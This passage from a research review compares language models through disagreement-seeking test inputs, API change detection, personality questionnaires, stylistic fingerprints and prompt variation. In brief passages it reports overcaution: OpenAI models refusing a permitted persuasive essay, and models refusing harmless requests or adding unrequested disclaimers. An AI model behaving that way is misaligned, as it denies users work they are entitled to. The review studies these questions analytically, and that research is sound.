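The evenly spaced set produced highly consistent human judgements, but every network predicted them almost as well as possible, so reliable measurements alone didn't separate the networks. The winner on the third set had learned to recover the settings of the graphics program that drew each face, and it won again on a second designed set that started from different random faces. It may have had an advantage because the same program drew the test faces.

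This study also built a form of rerun into its search. The researchers trained copies of each network from different random starting values, then looked for faces on which one copy predicted another copy of the same network better than any rival network did. This prevents the search from rewarding differences due only to chance in training.

Both studies used image models, where a program can adjust an input gradually and calculate the effect. Text is harder to adjust gradually, and many commercial language models do not reveal the necessary probabilities. Researchers who compare these models usually have to generate many candidate inputs and keep the ones on which the models disagree.

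### Requests that force a choice between values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, ran a large search for inputs on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that would be hard to answer without favouring one value over the other. It then wrote two more versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the two values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will save the company 50% on IT costs.

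This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed each model's answer on the scale. The standard deviation of the twelve ratings was calculated separately for each of the scenario's two values, and the larger is the disagreement score. A score of at least 1.5 counts as high, and means that at least two models' ratings must differ by three points or more. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

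The researchers wanted to use disagreement between models to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. If a specification is ambiguous, models trained to follow it may interpret it differently. The researchers tested this with five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies judged each response, and a response failed if the majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

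| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The increase in scenarios where at least one model fails is weak evidence of a faulty specification, because more varied responses are more likely to include a bad one. The last row is stronger evidence, because all five models failed together more often even though varied responses should make it easier for at least one to comply. Still, all five failed in only about one in twenty high-disagreement scenarios, so disagreement is a reason to examine a rule but does not prove it faulty.

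Disagreement among the judges is another source of doubt. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and overall agreement beyond chance was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to real ambiguity in the specification. That supports their claim that the specification is unclear, but it makes the exact failure rates uncertain.

In the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others did, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. These patterns come from thousands of scenarios, so chance variation in single responses is unlikely to explain them. A disagreement on one scenario is less reliable, because the score uses only one response from each model. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the result from five attempts 98.7% of the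 time at a temperature of zero, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.

Searching for disagreement also misses faults that models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the specification tells models to present any point of view on request. Comparing the models with each other would not have flagged the refusal. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this problem grows as models become more accurate, because their errors become more alike.

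### Inputs where two tokens are tied

Inputs on which a model and its later version disagree can be used to detect that the model has changed. Customers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which accepts requests and returns text, and the provider can replace or alter the model without notice. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect such changes with border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most probable first token of the response.

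A model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by d, then at temperature T

probability of the higher-scoring token = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the temperature is 0.01. On a border input, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, that token's probability rises to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt where d is 2, the same update might reduce d to 1.95, and the model would still choose the same token virtually every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect on a border input, while a small change becomes impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt.

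In theory, exact ties should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ones they found to rounding and to the variation between runs that affects even supposedly deterministic models. This variation makes the method possible, though it also complicates comparisons between two models.

To find border inputs, the method sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are exactly tied, three attempts will reveal both 75% of the time. The method then records 50 responses to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check sends the same five prompts three times each and compares the responses with the reference. It uses five prompts because three responses to an evenly tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, but the chance of this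 happening on all five is about one in a thousand.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. It scored a randomly chosen altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best rival method that used only output text reached 88% and would cost $67 a year.

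They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Most of the others lack such confirmation, so the rate of false alarms in real use is uncertain.

The method is sensitive to changes that may not matter to users. After a single training step on one example, the altered model looked more changed than the original 87% of the time. An alarm means that something is different, but it may be only the hardware, so the evaluator needs other tests to learn whether the model's behaviour has changed in any important way.

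A border input for one model was barely more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so an evaluator has to find a new set for each model. The overlap was clear when two providers offered the same model.

### How selection exaggerates differences

If an evaluator keeps only inputs on which two models disagree, the models will disagree on the whole test, however similar they usually are. Such selection also raised the measured failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, where at least one OpenAI model failed in 82.1% of scenarios selected for disagreement among those models but in only 23.9% of random ones. Even the random scenarios used requests written to create a conflict, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how often the models break the specification in ordinary use.

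Selecting prompts on which models disagree also picks up disagreements that are due to chance. In an example with invented numbers, two models answer the same 10,000 prompts. They always disagree on 200 prompts and always agree on 8,800. On the other 1,000, both models choose at random between the same two answers, so they disagree about half the time. One attempt per prompt will therefore produce about 700 disagreements. If the evaluator keeps those 700 prompts as a test, about 500 of them will be there by chance.

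| | Models disagree with each other | One model disagrees with itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected prompts, original attempts | 100% | not measured | |
| Selected prompts, fresh attempts | 64% | 36% | 29 points |
| Fresh random prompts | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

Rerunning the models on the selected prompts removes half of the chance disagreements. Subtracting each model's disagreement with itself removes the rest, but the result is still 29 points, about 14 times the true figure of 2%. More reruns cannot correct this, because real disagreements make up a far larger share of the selected prompts than of the original 10,000. To estimate how often the models differ, the evaluator needs fresh inputs that were not selected for disagreement, drawn from the kind of use that the claim is about.

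Selecting on disagreement can also make a relationship look weaker. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares how well models perform on each item with how confident they are. On one reading benchmark, the correlation across items was 0.591, but it fell to 0.230 among items that divided the models in both performance and confidence. Both figures are correct for the items they cover, but much of the original correlation came from items that nearly all the models passed or failed.

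In their study of faces, Golan and colleagues reply to the charge that controversial stimuli exaggerate the differences between models. They compare the stimuli to a magnifying glass and use the results to compare models, not to measure any model's quality in absolute terms. This defends their conclusion well, because they tested all six networks on the same images and the same network won on a second set. The size of its lead depends on how strongly the search selected for disagreement, but this doesn't undermine the claim that it predicted people's judgements better on such images.

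How the models rank can still depend on the images. In the earlier study of digits, the generative network was the best predictor over the whole set, but the discriminative networks were better on ordinary handwritten digits. In a second experiment, with photographs of animals and objects, the best predictor overall also did worse than another network on ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues conclude that no network matched people in general. Results on ordinary digits are more relevant when choosing a network to read ordinary handwriting.

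A random sample cannot replace the search, however, because it will usually miss rare differences. If two models diverge on one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A search might find one quickly, and repeated attempts could confirm that the difference is real. If none of the 1,000 random requests showed it, the evaluator could then conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about 0.3% of such requests.

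## Whether measured differences belong to the models or to their response habits

Testing two models on fresh inputs can show that they answer differently, but not why. One model may rate itself as more cautious than another because it is more cautious, or because it tends to pick high numbers whatever the question. Researchers disagree about which explanation usually applies, and much of the argument has been about personality questionnaires.

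Psychologists wrote personality questionnaires for people, who rate how far they agree with statements such as "I worry about things", often on a scale from 1 to 5. A person's score on a trait is their average rating across related statements. The most widely used traits are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models and compare the scores.

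Those who interpret the scores as traits of the models cite the stability of the scores. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave highly reliable results for each model. Profiles shifted between English and Chinese, but the models remained recognisable. However, a model with a fixed habit of picking high numbers would also produce the same profile every time, so repeating a test cannot show whether the scores reflect traits or response habits.

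The answers are less stable when the questionnaire changes. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models in 250 different orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

### How a habit becomes a trait score

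Response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one answer label, regardless of the item's content. Suppose a model rates its agreement with every statement as 4 out of 5. On a questionnaire of ten statements that all describe an extravert, it scores 4 and looks fairly extraverted. If five of the statements describe an introvert instead, the researcher reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6, so each 4 becomes a 2. The model's average score is then 3, the neutral midpoint.

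A second model that answers 2 to everything would score 2 on the one-way scale and 3 on the balanced one. The two models would differ by two points on the one-way scale and tie on the balanced one.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported in 2023 that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

### Evidence that response bias dominates

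Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between models comes from this bias. They gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open-weight and 10 proprietary) and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model rated every statement in a new conversation. Between 40% and 60% of the statements for each trait were reversed.

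Their method treats each respondent's average answers as a combination of trait and bias. On a scale from 1 to 5,

average on ordinary statements = trait + bias

average on reversed statements = 6 − trait + bias

A respondent with more of the trait gives higher answers to ordinary statements and lower answers to reversed ones, while a respondent with more bias gives higher answers to both. The average answers to the two kinds of statements will therefore correlate negatively across respondents if they differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

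The correlations for people ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five traits, and those for models from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues convert them into shares with the formula

share due to bias = (1 + correlation)/2

For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

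Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 statements. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, but bias would still account for about 78% to 87% of the variation. Among open-weight models, bias was only slightly smaller in larger models, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models showed less bias, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness they were close to a typical person. Bias may therefore be a smaller problem for a buyer comparing leading models, but ten models are too few to estimate how much smaller.

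Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often check a scale by testing whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. After researchers flip the scores on reversed items, those items reflect trait minus bias, while ordinary items reflect trait plus bias. Bias therefore raises the correlation between two ordinary items and lowers the correlation between an ordinary item and a reversed one.

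Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. On those with few or no reversed items, models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96. A psychologist would normally take such values as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, consistency fell to about zero. The share of reversed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 among models and −0.41 among people. The pattern for models held under all ten ways of presenting the questions.

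Tasks that involve choices had the same problem. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that prefers the label B will look like a risk-taker. The constant betting in CogBattery probably had a similar cause.

This is strong evidence against comparing models with questionnaires whose items are all worded in the same direction. It is weaker evidence that the models have no stable differences, because some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, and each model's bias kept its direction and size across similar instruments. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are not properties of the models, and they are right that the profiles don't show the traits they name. But a habit of giving high ratings is also a property of a model, and it would matter to anyone who uses the model to mark essays.

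### How little the models' scores differ

If bias explains a large share of the measured differences, that could also mean that the models barely differ in the traits. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores.

This 3% is a share of all variation in scores, while Meyer and colleagues' 81–90% is a share of only the variation between models. Both can be true if models differ little on these questionnaires and most of the difference between them comes from response bias.

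A share of 3% would not necessarily prevent a reliable ranking. If the 3% applied to single answers and the remaining variance were independent across statements, an average over 300 statements would have a reliability of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97/300), or 0.90. If it applied to scores already averaged over the statements, their reliability would be only 0.03, too low to rank the models.

Even a reliable ranking would be hard to interpret. In Zierahn and colleagues' data, four of the five traits had correlations of at least 0.92 with each other, so they were effectively a single trait. Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable answers. The shared trait may therefore largely reflect how favourably a model describes itself, although the correlations alone do not establish this.

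Balancing the questionnaire would not remove that kind of distortion. A model whose training rewarded agreeable answers will accept "I am kind" and reject "I am rude". Meyer and colleagues' method counts this pattern as a trait because the two answers move in opposite directions. Their trait share is therefore an upper limit on how much of the variation reflects behaviour that matches the models' descriptions of themselves.

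One explanation for all these results is that the questions do not suit language models. A model cannot go to parties, so its agreement with a statement about enjoying them has no obvious meaning. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original items did not describe models adequately but that adapted items could. Their adapted questionnaire still did not distinguish the models from one another, and Tosato and colleagues' adapted questions produced answers as unstable as the originals. Better wording is probably necessary but has not been enough. In the more conceptual *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues argue that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

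### Differences on particular words

The strongest evidence for real differences comes from Kriegmair and Wulff, who had ten models rate words instead of answering questions about personality. The models gave about 74.9 million ratings on 14 scales, including valence (how positive a word is), concreteness, and gender association (how strongly a word suggests male or female behaviour). Wulff also worked on the sceptical study with Meyer.

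In the variance decomposition, a habit of giving high or low ratings counted as part of the model effect, separate from the model-by-item interaction. On average, the interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance, while the models' agreement about which words rated higher or lower accounted for 32.1%.

| Scale | Share of variance due to interaction |
|---|---|
| Valence | 4.8% |
| Taste | 9.7% |
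| Arousal | 22.6% |
| Gender association | 34.0% |

The models therefore largely agree on which words are positive but disagree much more about which are masculine or feminine.

Kriegmair and Wulff ran a null test to check whether chance could produce these figures. They generated artificial ratings with the same spread of word effects, model effects and noise as the real data, but with no interaction. They then fitted the full equation to these ratings, repeating the process 100 times for each scale. The estimated interaction stayed below 0.033% of the variance, far less than the smallest figure from the real data.

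The null test rules out random noise, but not every response habit. The model effect captures only a constant shift in ratings, but some respondents use more of the scale than others. Suppose the average rating on a nine-point scale is 5, and one model places every word 1.5 times as far from 5 as the other models do. It will rate a word at 8 where the others give 7, and at 2 where they give 3. Its average rating is still 5, so the model effect is zero. The differences of +1 and −1 count as interaction, even though they come only from the model's wider use of the scale.

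Stretching of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole interaction. That would require the models' stretching factors to have a standard deviation of about √(16.9/32.1), or 0.7, around an average of 1. Some models would then show almost no differences between words, and others would show differences at least 70% larger than average. This is a rough calculation from average shares, and smaller variation in stretching could still explain part of the interaction.

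Kriegmair and Wulff's second test gives a better reason to doubt that explanation. They measured each model's deviations, meaning how far it departed from the shared view of each word after allowing for its general bias. They predicted a model's deviations on one of the 14 scales from its deviations on the other 13, then repeated the prediction using other models' deviations. A model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' did. If every model merely stretched the shared view, all the deviations would be multiples of the same pattern. The regression corrects for such multiples, so other models' deviations should have predicted about as well as the model's own.

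These ratios are relative, however. A ratio of 3 could mean that a model's own deviations explain 30% of the variance and other models' deviations explain 10%, or that the figures are 3% and 1%. The ratios show that a model's deviations on different scales are related, but not how accurately anyone could predict its view of a new subject.

Some of the interaction could also come from how a model reads the instructions. The arousal scale ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm", the reverse of the usual convention. A model that ignored the labels and used 9 for excitement would appear highly individual, because its ratings would differ from the others' on nearly every exciting or calming word. It is unknown whether any model did this, but arousal had one of the largest interactions. Repeating the ratings with the scale reversed would show how much of the interaction depends on the scale's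 direction.

These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, who found little evidence of general tendencies apart from bias. A personality score averages over items, so it can show only a general tendency. The word ratings show departures on particular items, which averaging removes.

### Identifying a model from its writing

Models are also easy to recognise from ordinary text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Smith et al. (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, also found it fairly easy to tell which model had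 written a text.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the answers and trained it again.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
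| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Kriegmair and Wulff regard most of this signal as style, the written equivalent of a response habit. The first rows support this view. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often wrote "according to" and "based on". A simple classifier that counted single words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time.

Sun and colleagues argue that meaning matters too, because the classifier still worked after another model had rewritten the answers. Paraphrases and translations remove characteristic phrases, but they can keep the order of points, the amount of detail and the length. Summaries remove more of these features, and accuracy fell by almost 40 points. It was still nearly three times the rate for guessing, so some of the difference seems to lie in the content of the answers. Style and structure probably account for most of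 the classifier's accuracy.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of a difference, because a classifier can combine many small clues. In an invented example, one common word makes up 5% of one model's text and 4% of another's. In a 500-word answer, the word would appear about 25 times for the first model and 20 for the second, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. A reader could not identify the model from that word alone. But if 20 words differed by this much and varied independently, a classifier that combined them would be right about 99% of the time, even if the two models gave the same advice in every answer.

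Training can change this signature quickly. Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A signature may therefore reflect the text a model learned from most recently more than its abilities.

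*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) bases its case for individuality on the linguistic concept of an idiolect, one person's distinctive way of using language. The chapter argues that models' output is similarly stable, individual and unique, but warns that the term may make models seem more human than they are. The concept describes the evidence on style reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether the models also differ in their judgements.

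### Similar answers in different words

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) emphasises how similar models' open-ended answers are. Kriegmair and Wulff cite it alongside the finding that the models broadly agree about words. Models can make the same points in recognisably different words, so this similarity need not conflict with 97% accuracy in naming the source.

Sun and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt were more alike when they came from the same model than when they came from different models. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, answers from the same model scored 0.660 on average and answers from different models scored 0.499, about three quarters as much. The gap was wider on a measure closer to meaning, where the scores were 0.482 and 0.220.

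Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on all but one of the models, then used them to test which of those models the omitted model's answers most resembled. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Grok's answers were easy to distinguish from ChatGPT's when the classifier had been trained on both, but they were closer to ChatGPT's than to those of the other models. A test that measures only whether two models are distinguishable would miss this resemblance.

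### Whether the differences predict behaviour

A measured difference is more clearly a property of the models if it predicts what they do outside the test. Questionnaire scores have mostly failed to predict this. Jung et al. (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and found that the scores did not match models' behaviour on related tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

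Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the problem was using traits designed for people. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five highly consistent scales, including guardedness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 model responses to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 for the same five qualities.

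The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Unreliable ratings cannot explain a correlation this low, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models its interval included zero. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

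The same study provides some of the best evidence that models do differ in behaviour. Three language models rated all 2,500 answers, and their ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.63 with people's. Human and model ratings therefore both showed which systems were more cautious, although the systems' self-descriptions did not. But language models are not a safe substitute for human raters. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings and only 0.18 with people's, so checking one model's self-description with another model could make a poor questionnaire look valid.

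Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models how they intended to approach a specific task, such as how carefully they would play a card game, and then had the models do it in the same conversation. On three of the four tasks, covering risk-taking, honesty and flattery, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, similar to the figure for people. The models' Big Five scores barely predicted their behaviour.

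These correlations describe how each model varies across settings, not how models differ from one another. Each model answered a questionnaire under about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions, and the researchers checked whether it behaved more cautiously in the runs where it had expressed more caution. Such a correlation could be strong in every model even if the model that expressed the most caution on the questionnaire were the least cautious in practice. A model may also have been following its earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between the model's answers and flattery disappeared.

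Nobody has yet shown that the word-level deviations predict behaviour. Kriegmair and Wulff list this as an open question, along with whether the deviations persist when a word appears in a realistic context.

A study of gender association could test both, since that scale had the largest interaction. The researchers would collect ratings with the scale running in each direction and keep the deviations that appeared both times. They would then ask the same models, in separate conversations, to write stories about people in many occupations. If a model rates "engineer" as more masculine than other models do, after allowing for its general bias, its stories should contain more male engineers than theirs. Across occupations, a model's deviations should predict its own stories better than other models' deviations do.

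That result would show that the differences belong to the models and affect what they write. If the deviations disappeared when the scale was reversed, they would be response habits. If they persisted but did not predict the stories, the models would have stable individual ways of rating words, which a buyer could ignore unless the job involved giving ratings.

The equivalent test for general traits needs many more models, because each model contributes only one score per trait. Hedge and colleagues calculated that detecting a correlation of 0.30 takes 84 respondents, over three times as many as the 25 models in Contreras's study.

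## Whether averaging over prompts and attempts removes noise or real differences

An evaluator can reduce the influence of one author's wording by asking each question in several ways, several times, and averaging the results. Supporters of averaging treat variation between prompts and attempts as noise, because a single prompt may suit one model and put it ahead of a better one. Critics reply that models differ in how consistently they answer when a question is reworded, and that an average hides this difference.

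### How a single prompt can mislead

Changing the prompt can move a model many places in a creativity ranking. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times per model. A program scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. Grok 4.1 ranked first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet, but fell as low as 11th on other prompts. It ranked third over all ten prompts. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second on every prompt.

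Haase and colleagues divided the variance in originality and in the number of ideas per response among four sources. For the number of ideas, the interaction is the variance left after subtracting the other three sources.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated attempts at one prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

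The last row is the within-model variance, which is the chance variation between one model's responses to the same prompt. It accounted for about a tenth of the variance in originality and a third of the variance in the number of ideas.

The interaction between model and prompt and the within-model variance both affect a ranking by originality. The large effect of the prompt itself doesn't if every model receives the same prompt, just as the difficulty of shared items doesn't. The formula for the generalizability coefficient gives a reliability of 0.64 for ranking these models by originality from one attempt at one prompt. A hundred attempts at that prompt would raise the reliability to 0.77, while a single attempt at each of ten prompts would raise it to 0.95. For the number of ideas, the three figures are 0.54, 0.82 and 0.92. Rerunning one prompt cannot average out the interaction, so an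 evaluator who wants a ranking that holds across prompts has to use several.

These coefficients apply only to plastic bottles, since the study used a single task. Some of the ten prompts in effect asked for more originality, such as the one that told the model to avoid generic ideas. The four prompts with minor changes, such as a rewording or added spelling mistakes, scored about the same as the plain one. Grok's success with the persona prompt may therefore reflect a real ability to act on that kind of instruction. The variance between models was three times as large under the persona prompt as under the plain one (0.112 against 0.037), and Haase and colleagues recommend such prompts for telling models apart. Averaging over all ten prompts would understate the difference between models under the persona prompt.

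When prompts differ only in wording, scores usually move much less. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) compared 13 models on original questions and on paraphrases checked for equivalent meaning. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, although up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model's average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy on the original. The models may have seen the original wording in training, or the paraphrases may have been less clear. The drops differed by at most about 3 points between models, so they could change the ranking only of models that were already close.

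The research organisation Epoch AI reported a similar result in a newsletter post about GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The open-weight model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and its scores varied about as much when a single setup was rerun. The differences between setups were not statistically significant, but a test with so few questions could easily miss a real effect of two or three points.

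### What an average over phrasings hides

Suppose model A always solves half the questions in a test and never solves the rest. Model B solves each question on only half of its phrasings. An evaluator draws ten phrasings of each question independently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over phrasings | 50% | 50% |
| Questions right on all ten phrasings | 50% | 0.1% |
| Questions right on at least one phrasing | 50% | 99.9% |

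B's chance of answering all ten phrasings correctly is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1%. A company that passes answers on without checking them should choose A, because it can learn which questions A answers correctly and rely on it for those. If a program can check the answers, as in Wang's example, B is the better choice.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, developed a way of measuring this difference. They define a question's accessibility, for a given model, as the probability that the model answers it correctly when someone picks one of its equivalent phrasings at random. They estimate it as the share of tested phrasings that the model gets right. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these values for all the questions in a benchmark. Writing a for the accessibility of one question, they calculate

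mean accessibility = average of a

Reliable@k = average of a^k

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − a)^k

Reliable@k is the chance that a model succeeds on all of k randomly chosen phrasings of a question, and Access@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one. As k grows, Reliable@k approaches the share of questions the model answers correctly on every phrasing, called the reliable share. Access@k approaches the share it answers correctly on at least some phrasings, called the latent share. "Reliable" here describes a model's answers, not how consistently a test ranks models.

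Faghih and colleagues also plot a reliability curve, which shows the share of questions whose accessibility reaches each level from 0 to 1. The curve starts at the latent share and ends at the reliable share, and the area under it equals the mean accessibility. In the invented example, A's curve is flat at 50%, while B's stays at 100% up to an accessibility of 0.5 and then drops to zero. The areas under the two curves are equal, and the curves cross once. Faghih and colleagues prove that whenever this happens, the model whose curve is higher after the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and no better on Access@k.

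They looked for such cases on six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each and at least five phrasings of every question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the phrasings, and other language models checked that the meaning had not changed. People who reviewed a sample agreed with those checks about 97% of the time.

In two comparisons, averaging hid substantial differences between models. On BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same mean accessibility. But GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points when all five phrasings had to succeed (Reliable@5) and trailed by 6.8 points when one success was enough (Access@5). The largest reversal was on MMLU, between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Their means were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

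It is harder to say how common such differences are. Faghih and colleagues examined 164 pairs of models with accuracies within 3 points of each other, and in 143 of them (87%) the reliable shares differed by more than the accuracies did. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had selected the pairs for small gaps in accuracy, and almost any other measure would tend to show larger gaps. The 40 pairs in which the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share are better evidence. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of them, while chance alone would produce about four among all 164 pairs.

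The same caution applies to the finding that Access@5 and Reliable@5 put models in opposite orders in 53% of the 118 pairs with nearly equal mean accessibility. With two phrasings,

Access@2 + Reliable@2 = 2 × mean accessibility

so if two models have exactly the same mean, a lead on one measure always comes with an equal deficit on the other. Some reversals among near-ties are therefore a matter of arithmetic, however small the differences. Only 11 of the 118 pairs differed by more than 2 points in both directions, and eight of those differences were significant both ways. Large reversals affected roughly one near-tied pair in ten.

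Among models of more varied ability, averaging mostly preserves the overall ranking. Accuracy on the original wording and mean accessibility ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's τ between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The rankings by reliable share and by latent share agreed less well, with a τ between 0.56 and 0.85.

### Separating wording from luck

With one attempt per phrasing, model B's profile could also arise by luck, so the evaluator has to repeat each phrasing.

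Faghih and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, using seven phrasings per question and five attempts per phrasing. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different phrasings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same phrasing. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across phrasings and 6.6% of the time when the same phrasing was repeated. The wording clearly mattered, but more than a third of the disagreement across phrasings would probably have occurred without rewording.

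They also compared spreading five attempts over five phrasings with repeating one phrasing five times. Spreading the attempts raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. An evaluator who only reruns a fixed prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how dependable a model is for people who word their requests differently.

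Consistency can also change when developers alter a model, even if accuracy barely moves. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. On MMLU, reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on average, but 25% of questions became more accessible, 32% became less so, and the share answered reliably fell by 10.9 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but its share of reliably answered questions fell by 4.4 points.

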